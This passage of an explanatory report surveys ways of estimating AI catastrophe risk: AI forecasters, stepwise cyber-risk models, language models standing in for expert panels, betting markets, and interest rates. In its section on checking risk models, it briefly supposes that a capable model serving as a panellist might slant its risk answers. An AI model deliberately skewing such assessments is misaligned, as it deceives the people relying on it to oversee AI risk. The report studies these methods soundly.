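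The four models' estimates also differ. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median is 6%, so the middle two estimates, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, must average 6%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. Opus 5's estimate is therefore at most a third of any other model's, including Fable 5.1's, although Anthropic made both. If developers trained their models to give a convenient answer about AI risk, one would expect estimates from two models made by the same company to be closer together.

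### The record behind the machines

The argument for listening to these models is that they forecast ordinary questions accurately. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own forecasting benchmark, which the Institute considers some reason to think that AI forecasting may now be the best available. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the top humans on traditional questions, both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest.

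Alexander adds that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built by forecasting companies, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. AIRO uses general models, which it chooses by their score on an index of overall capability rather than by their forecasting record. The models have research tools, which should help, but some of the track record that makes AI forecasts credible comes from systems that aren't on AIRO's panel.

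Alexander thinks researchers now mainly need to learn how far this skill extends beyond ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts are first on the list of challenges, and AIRO already publishes some. In September, the models' median forecast for the top score on the capability index in March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score that, by its own forecast, had only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Nobody yet knows whether such adjustments are accurate.

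AI models can't be paid for accuracy, so any incentive to be accurate has to come from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and they score its predictions with the logarithmic rule. That rule is proper, but it scores predictions of what people wrote, so the model mainly learns which probabilities of extinction people tend to give. Later training rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, and raters may prefer a moderate probability to an extreme one. Developers can also train a model on forecasting questions that have already resolved, with a proper score as the reward. This is the closest equivalent to paying a forecaster for accuracy, and it has the same limit, because no question about 2050 has resolved.

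The models' estimates are also not independent of the human ones. LEAP's ninth survey was online before AIRO's first forecasts, and a model that searches the web for the probability of an AI catastrophe can easily find it, along with Amodei's 25% and years of argument about both. All four models probably learned from much of the same text. As with reciprocal scoring, a shared bias would not show up as disagreement, so the median of the four models' estimates may be little more informative than one good model's estimate.

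One advantage of AI forecasters is that their accuracy on rare events is easier to test. A test of 1% forecasts needs about 300 independent questions, which is more than most people will ever answer. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks per problem. AI models can answer thousands of questions about bank failures, dam bursts and coups within days. In a year or two, researchers could know whether events to which a model gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. This would not directly test the model's 6% estimate for 2050, but no human panel has a comparable record. Some risk modellers have started using AI models in place of human panellists, for questions much narrower than the chance of catastrophe.

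## Risk models that multiply estimates for separate steps

A panellist who gives a 2% probability of an AI catastrophe has done the whole calculation in their head, where nobody can inspect it. Engineers who assess reactors and aircraft write the calculation down. They split an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Suppose a disaster requires a pump to fail (1 in 100), the backup to fail as well (1 in 10) and the operators to miss the alarm (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, even if the three have never happened together. The method is attractive for AI because it lets people estimate the probability of an unprecedented event from parts they know something about.

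Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers used fault trees, which start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from one failure and branch forward to the possible outcomes. Aviation regulators also use probabilities to set limits. In the US, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all of them supplement probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events.

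### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

The most detailed attempt to apply the method to AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps, which they developed by modelling cyberattacks.

The modellers first choose scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible and representative. Second, they break each scenario into factors:

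expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage of the attack. The modelers use incident reports and past cases to estimate every factor for a world without AI, then ask a specialist to review the results. To test whether reviewers pay attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

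The fourth step is to choose evidence about AI, which for now means benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In the fifth, experts estimate how AI would change each factor. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and ask the experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably complete. Finally, the modellers combine the answers. Because the factors are multiplied together, expected damage would roughly double if AI raised all four by 20% (1.2⁴ = 2.07).

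For the fifth step, SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone to give four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then meet to discuss their answers, while superforecasters probe their reasoning. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers aggregate these second estimates. The protocol differs from a Delphi study, in which the experts stay anonymous.

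The superforecasters hold the experts accountable for their reasoning because nobody can check their estimates for accuracy. The experts are estimating how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed with a hypothetical AI model. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi* that any single success or failure is compatible with a wide range of success rates. A proper scoring rule therefore has little evidence to score the estimates against, even in the long run.

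To aggregate the answers, the modellers turn each expert's range into a probability curve. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If a curve runs from 10 to 150 attackers and peaks at 20, its mean is 40, twice the best guess. The mean depends heavily on the upper limit, which experts usually know least about. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly damage.

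### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts made estimates for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates, and then do it all a second time. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

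In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected yearly damage above the baseline. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. The falls in the other two scenarios seem to be partly an artefact. The specialists Claude invented expected clumsy AI tools to hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

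The human experts were very uncertain. Their mean for total damage was above the 75th percentile of the simulated results, so fewer than a quarter of the simulations reached it. They were also more uncertain when the hypothetical AI was more capable. They disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed one.

Some experts also seem to have been poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

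On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The risk estimates for scenarios that only Claude assessed may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

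SaferAI has an interest in the method's success. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and SaferAI has begun working with the European Commission and several AI safety institutes. However, SaferAI has also published its assumptions and invited criticism, so an estimate skewed to suit its interests would be harder to hide than in a p(doom) given without its assumptions.

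### How errors multiply

Two experts who put each step of a scenario at 30% and 50% might feel that they roughly agree. Over five steps, their totals are

0.30⁵ = 0.24% and 0.50⁵ = 3.1%,

a thirteenfold difference. In general, if every estimate is off by a factor f in the same direction, a product of n steps is off by fⁿ. Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor of 1.67, the typical error in the total is about threefold.

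Dependence between steps can matter even more. Multiplying is exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × ...

Suppose that defences are weak in half of all cases, where an attacker has a 90% chance at each of five steps, and strong in the other half, where the chance is 10%. The average for every step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 3.1%. The true probability is

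(0.90⁵ + 0.10⁵) / 2 = 29.5%.

An attacker who gets through the first step is probably facing weak defences, so the chance of success at the second step is 82% rather than 50%. Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume success at the previous step, but experts still have to raise each estimate by the right amount. An expert who keeps thinking of the average case will give estimates that are far too low.

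The four main factors also affect one another. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and victims will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models, however, treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. Modelling every relationship would take many more estimates, since ten factors form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that poor estimates of these relationships could make a model worse.

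Then there are the routes to disaster that nobody listed. Modellers can allow for them with a "leak" term, L, the probability that harm arrives some other way:

total = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − modelled probability).

If the modelled probability is 0.24% and the leak, which covers paths outside the model, is 1%, the total is 1.24%, and the five-step analysis accounts for only about a fifth of it. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every path. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk because they leave out some paths.

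A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would be better to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly for the yearly damage, because they would then consider profits, defences and government reactions, which the multiplication leaves out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that on a broad question each may be picturing a different scenario. The commenter gave little weight to agreement on narrow questions, arguing that experts who agree about the steps but not the total must disagree about how to combine the steps, and that the organisers hide this disagreement by choosing the method of combination themselves.

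A stepwise model can show which stage of an attack stops most attackers, which helps defenders even if the total is wrong. On the accuracy of the total, the commenter's case seems stronger. SaferAI cites older research in favour of splitting questions up, but concedes that multiplying the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. It would like to compare the two methods.

### Mean and median risk

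Uncertainty about the steps also makes the average risk differ from the typical one. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, used this to argue that most people overestimate the danger. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps that lead from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to an existential catastrophe caused by an AI beyond human control, with no deadline. The six average answers multiply to

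0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 = 18.7%.

The author then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random separately for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. The geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because a high estimate for one step cannot offset a low estimate for another. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives 1.3%, and a final step cannot raise that product, even at 100%.

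The argument is right about the typical result, but the estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% because the kind of average changed. When a computer draws the steps independently, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the 5,000 results still average about 18.7%. The ordinary mean is usually the relevant one for a decision. Suppose a coin toss has fixed the risk of a disaster at either 50% or 1%, and nobody has seen the coin. A fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens is $25.50, based on the ordinary mean. The geometric mean would give a price of $7.07, and buyers would profit on average at the seller's expense. The essay includes the caveat that 1.6% may not be the fair betting odds.

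Mixing answers from different people is also questionable. If an optimist puts each of the six steps at 20% and a pessimist puts each at 90%, their own totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.8% and a median of 0.6%, and most of the combinations match neither person's views. SaferAI avoids this by drawing all the values in a simulation from the same expert. In the essay's survey, the average answer to a direct question about the total was 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7%, as one would expect if people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others.

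The result also depends on a single chain in which every step must go wrong. If humanity instead has to avoid several separate dangers, the chances of avoiding each one are multiplied, and the typical risk is then higher than the average. The essay acknowledges that its conclusion needs specific assumptions about the structure of the risk. Its suggestion to find out which structure is correct depends less on them. For example, researchers could study whether people could contain an AI that had begun to gain power, since the answer would move the estimate a long way up or down.

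### Language models on the panel

A nuclear risk assessment published in 1990 used several hundred experts over several years. *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, tests whether language models could do such work. Five copies of a model play the specialists in a Delphi study, and another copy summarises their arguments between rounds. (Fritz is also among the co-authors of SaferAI's cyber study, which supplied one of the comparisons.)

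Nobody knows the true values of the quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz began with quantities they could check. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the systems.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | Correlation with true scores, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error of the two panels | Error from guessing the average |
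|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations disappeared or turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers. Still, filling a gap in a list of known scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware. The panellists also gave ranges that were too narrow to rely on, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

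The second test compared the panels with human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of specialists had estimated the probability of one step in a cyberattack, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first group by 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. On the ransomware scenario, the panels again matched the experts on probabilities but not on quantities. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both panels gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120.

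Being able to repeat the exercise quickly proved useful. Both panels had estimated ransom payments below the baseline, which made no sense. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had multiplied the average payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question was only about victims who paid. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A human panel would have needed weeks to repeat the exercise and might never have revealed the misunderstanding.

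However, five invented specialists played by one model are close to a single opinion. In the first round of the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the gap between characters to 0.5 points but the gap between models only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first round and by the differences between models.

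### Reactor estimates and the accident record

Nuclear engineers have used stepwise models long enough to compare an early estimate with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core-melt accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

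If the estimate was right, the chance of three or more accidents was about 8%. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but even after half a century the evidence is weak, because a rate three times as high would make the observed number of accidents less than four times as likely. The comparison is also rough, because the study examined American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. In the US alone, the estimate implies about 0.25 expected accidents over nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and there has been one.

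Multiplying probabilities as if events were independent can greatly understate the risk when the events share a cause. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down within days because one tsunami had disabled the site's power supplies. If the meltdowns had been independent, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance in a given year, the chance of all three happening in the same year would have been (1/20,000)³, or one in eight trillion.

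The study was more successful at identifying the sources of danger. American regulators had once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. The study found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979 but later built its safety rules on the same method, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

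This method suits nuclear reactors better than AI. Engineers know a reactor's parts, can test them, and have operating records from hundreds of similar reactors. General-purpose AI systems change quickly, work in open-ended settings, and can fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the risk model. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* splits another cyber risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and draws on a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, which is much more capable than earlier models.

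### Checking a model before the disaster

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 report draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, who counted validation among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but waiting for AI catastrophes to test a risk model would defeat the model's purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage vary widely, and incident databases rarely record whether AI played a part. Once criminals use AI for everything, nobody will be able to observe a baseline level of cybercrime without it.

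Modellers can vary the inputs to find which estimates affect the output most, but this doesn't show whether those estimates are right. They can also build several models with different structures. If the models give different estimates of the damage but rank the same precaution as the most effective, a government can still act on that ranking. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is harder, because that requires an upper bound on the risk and the models probably give a lower bound.

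Using language models instead of human experts is partly circular, because the models are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A sufficiently capable model might slant its answers. Human modellers have interests too, and workshop participants wanted to bar organisations that sell services to a developer from auditing that developer's risk model.

The most promising checks test one part of a risk model at a time. In a randomised trial, some novices attempt a task with an AI model and others without it, and researchers compare the difference in results with the experts' estimate for that step. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials, which would allow the experts' predictions to be scored. One of their risk models also contains a real-world forecast that, once AI systems can complete all the tasks in BountyBench, a common type of ransomware attack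 should increase enough for security companies to notice. But AI and defences will both have changed by then, and it will be hard to tell how much of any increase AI caused.

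## Bets on catastrophe and the evidence from bond prices

Traders, unlike panellists and risk modellers, lose money when they are wrong, which is one reason to trust a market price for AI extinction more than a stated opinion. Economists have looked for such a price in direct bets on catastrophe and in bonds, whose value depends on what investors expect of the coming decades. Both kinds of evidence have the same problem, which is that traders would have no use for money after an extinction.

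### A contract that cannot pay out

Suppose a market offers contracts on whether AI will kill everyone within four years. A Yes contract pays $100 if it does, and a No contract pays $100 if it doesn't. Nobody would be alive to spend the $100 after extinction, so a Yes contract is worth nothing to hold. A trader who thinks the chance of extinction is 50% and one who thinks it is 0.1% should both refuse to buy it, and the price should fall towards zero.

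It may stop well short of zero, because buyers of No have to wait for their money. If savings earn 4% a year, $100 in four years is worth

100 / 1.04⁴ = $85.48

today. Nobody gains by paying more than that for No, so even traders who think extinction impossible have no reason to push the price of Yes below about $14.50. An onlooker could easily take that price for a 14.5% chance of extinction.

People who do buy Yes are stating an opinion or hoping to sell at a higher price later. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls". Mana is the play currency of Manifold, the site that hosts the markets. The weighting favours members who have predicted well on ordinary questions, but a doom market gives them no reward for using that skill.

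Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is highly likely, tried to avoid the problem with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market is due to close without an answer in 2027, so traders can profit only from price changes before then. This rewards them for predicting what other traders will think, much as reciprocal scoring does, and neither method detects a mistake that everyone shares. In about early 2025 the market's price was 13%, while the price of a similar market without the early closing date was 5%. The gap may come from the different incentives, or from Yudkowsky's market attracting people who agree with him.

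### Prices that contradict each other

In another set of Manifold markets, traders bet on how many people AI would kill in a single disaster before 2029 by acting maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. At about the same time, they put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 55% and the chance of at least 10,000 at 56%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

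In a busy market, someone would have made money from the mistake by buying Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 and No on 10,000 deaths for 44, a total of 99.

| Deaths in the worst AI disaster | Yes on 1,000 pays | No on 10,000 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 or more | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The trader profits whatever happens, but may earn only 1 mana on 99 after waiting almost four years. Each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders, and none of them had made the trade. Prices like these probably reflect the opinions of the last few people who traded.

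Manifold's longer-range markets had a similar problem. The prices for extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%, about the same as the price in Yudkowsky's market for 2030. Taken literally, these prices imply that nearly all the risk from AI through 2150 falls before 2030.

### The optimist pays first

A bet on extinction can reward the pessimist if the optimist pays in advance and is repaid with interest should the world survive. In 2007, Yudkowsky proposed a version in which the optimist would make yearly payments until the predicted date of the apocalypse, and the pessimist would then pay back double. According to John_Maxwell, in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, Yudkowsky later concluded that it wouldn't work.

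A single payment is easier to analyse. An optimist hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays an amount R in ten years if anyone is alive. At 4% interest, $100 grows to $148 in that time. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at q is indifferent when the expected repayment equals $148, so

(1 − q) × R = $148, or R = $148 / (1 − q).

| | Chance of extinction within ten years | Acceptable repayment |
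|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 20% | Up to 148 / 0.80 = $185 |
| Optimist | 1% | At least 148 / 0.99 = $149.50 |

Any repayment between $150 and $185 suits both. If they agree on $165, the pessimist expects to repay $132 on average and the optimist expects to receive $163.

The deal is fragile, though. If the optimist sees a 10% chance that the pessimist won't pay even in a surviving world, the minimum repayment they'll accept rises to $166. At about 19% it reaches $185 and no deal is possible. That much default risk is plausible, because the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the predicted catastrophe and may then have trouble repaying it. An optimist who could earn 7% a year elsewhere would ask for $199, which also rules out a deal.

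Security solves the default problem but removes the point of the bet. To guarantee $165 in ten years, the pessimist would have to lock up about $111 today at 4%. They would receive $100, give up $111, and get nothing else in either future. (A house is better security, since the borrower can go on living in it.)

Bank loans also undermine the bet, because a bank can't collect its debts after human extinction either. Anyone who can borrow at 4% should prefer repaying a bank $148 to repaying the optimist $165, whatever they think of AI. The terms of a bet are therefore evidence of beliefs only when the pessimist can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

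### Two bets with Bryan Caplan

The economist Bryan Caplan, who dismisses the danger, has made two such bets. In January 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, the world has survived if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

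Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below that. The bet's break-even probability depends heavily on the assumed real rate. It is 35% at a rate of 2%, 17% at 4%, and zero at 5.5%.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer much from the bet. He explained in a comment on Caplan's post that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had never lost one, so he had jokingly tried to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity survive. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate "it's really just a loan".

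*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Greg Colbourn received $250 from Caplan and owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, less than four years later. The implied real interest rate is at least 19% a year. Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind in 2024, in which the optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he is alive at the end of 2027. He had no steady income and couldn't get a bank loan, but his main motive was to show that he took the danger seriously. A bet made partly for publicity can have terms that look bad even to someone who shares the bettor's beliefs.

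Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they meant it. But a sincere believer can have good reason not to borrow. Someone who sees a 20% risk over ten years should accept an interest rate of up to 6.3% instead of 4%, and most unsecured loans cost more than that. By their own estimate, they also have an 80% chance of living to repay the debt. The argument has more force against people who think the end is nearly certain and very close.

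### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, suggested trading something that keeps its value until just before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he proposed selling tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Each ticket would reserve a place for a particular period, and its price should rise when traders expect a disaster in that period.

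The price would also rise if people became richer or interest rates fell. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each shelter with a nearby hotel that is equally basic but offers little protection. The indicator is the number of hotel tickets needed to buy one shelter ticket. If d is the chance of a disaster during the stay, and a safe place in a disaster is worth V ordinary stays, the ratio is roughly

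1 + d × V.

A ratio of 1.5 implies a risk of 0.005% if V is 10,000, but only 0.0005% if V is 100,000. Since nobody knows V, the ratio can't give the level of risk. It may still show whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, which was Hanson's main interest. Some tickets would be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy and others only if it didn't, so one could compare the two ratios.

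Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. But a ticket is useful only if its holder arrives in time and the staff honour it. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox raises the further objection that such a market covers only futures in which shelters help. They might help in a nuclear war or a pandemic, including one that AI had helped to start. An AI intent on killing everyone could presumably reach a shelter in a mine, so the tickets would not cover the scenario that worries Yudkowsky most.

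### Markets on events people survive

Even with a working shelter market, traders would learn little from experience. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that people who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it do fine until the disaster. The market therefore removes the pessimists whether or not they are right. The post suggests markets on near misses and smaller accidents, which happen often enough that both groups would lose money when they are wrong.

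Such contracts can pay out, but they need careful definitions. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value. The rules of a market on whether AI would cause $1 trillion of damage would have to specify whether such a loss counted. It is also hard to infer the probability of large disasters from that of small ones. Even a perfectly accurate market on AI events that kill 50 people would do little to test the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

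People can also bet on AI's power instead of its dangers. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US economic output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. The bet breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. Government statistics can settle it, but both sides can ignore any future in which AI kills everyone first, since nobody would then pay or collect.

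### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

The bond market is much larger than any of these. A government bond pays money in 10 or 30 years, and investors should want it less if they expect to be dead or much richer by then. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon.

Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar of spending now and gets it back later with interest. They need a higher rate if they are impatient, if they may not live to be repaid, or if they will be so much richer that the extra money hardly matters. In a simple model, the rate at which people are just willing to lend is roughly

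r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ is time preference (impatience), δ is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. The last symbol, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives these rates:

| Expected future | Yearly extinction risk (δ) | Growth (g) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0 | 2% | 3% |
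| AI doubles growth | 0 | 4% | 5% |
| AI may kill everyone | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| AI causes explosive growth | 0 | 30% | 31% |

People save less when they expect either a good or a bad AI future, and this raises the interest rate in both cases. The second and third rows therefore show the same rate, even though one assumes a good future and the other a bad one.

Real rates were far below this level. The US 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. Chow and his co-authors put an influential set of forecasts into a fuller model, with a yearly chance of transformative AI that rose from 2% before 2030 to 4% after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model's 30-year rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. Changing the chance of extinction from zero to 100% raised the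 rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so in this model we can learn almost nothing from interest rates about whether investors expect AI to go well.

Chow and colleagues offered two readings of the low rates. Investors may have weighed the evidence well, and transformative AI is probably decades away, or they may be badly wrong, and anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising. Chow and colleagues estimated that if rates were three percentage points too low, at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. They leaned towards the first reading because professional investors rarely miss that much money. The gap was still there more than three years later. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, includes a discussion of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not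 yet showing up in interest rates.

Interest rates are at best a test of large, near-term risks. Evan Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1.05% a year, which would add roughly one percentage point to the ten-year rate. If investors shared the expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and every such catastrophe meant extinction, the effect would be about 0.08 points. The 30-year rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, war and central bank policy, so an effect of 0.08 points would be too small to detect.

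### When the formula may fail

The formula assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth also brings better products. If a dollar in 2045 could buy a cure for ageing, people might save more today, which would push rates down. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, concede that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become. Rates would then not respond to the prospect of good AI futures but would still rise with the risk of extinction.

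Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed, and they can move in opposite directions in two models by the economist Caleb Maresca. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. An economist who doesn't know which model is closer to reality can't tell whether low rates are evidence against transformative AI.

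Expecting a disaster that people survive lowers interest rates, whereas expecting extinction raises them. Someone who expects a war or a depression wants savings to live on afterwards, so demand for safe bonds goes up and interest rates go down. Expecting an AI catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity but leave banks working could therefore lower rates.

Chow and his co-authors searched for studies of how existential risk affects interest rates and found essentially none, so they relied on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but few bond investors have information about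 AI as definite as a Huntington's diagnosis.

Another objection is that interest rates may reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than the judgement of the best-informed investors. Suppose a fund manager becomes certain that AI will kill everyone in five years. A bet on higher rates pays only if other investors come to agree while the manager still has time to enjoy the profit. If they never do, the bet is as useless as a Yes contract on extinction. The manager could also spend more and save less, but one person's spending is too small to affect rates in a world with hundreds of trillions of dollars in assets. Perhaps tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before rates moved.

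Chow and his co-authors reply that this objection requires AI to go from harmless to deadly almost overnight, before markets catch on. That reply is fair for anyone who expects a gradual build-up, but such people can also buy shares in AI companies, which may pay better than a bet on interest rates. Their money then goes into shares rather than the bond market.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

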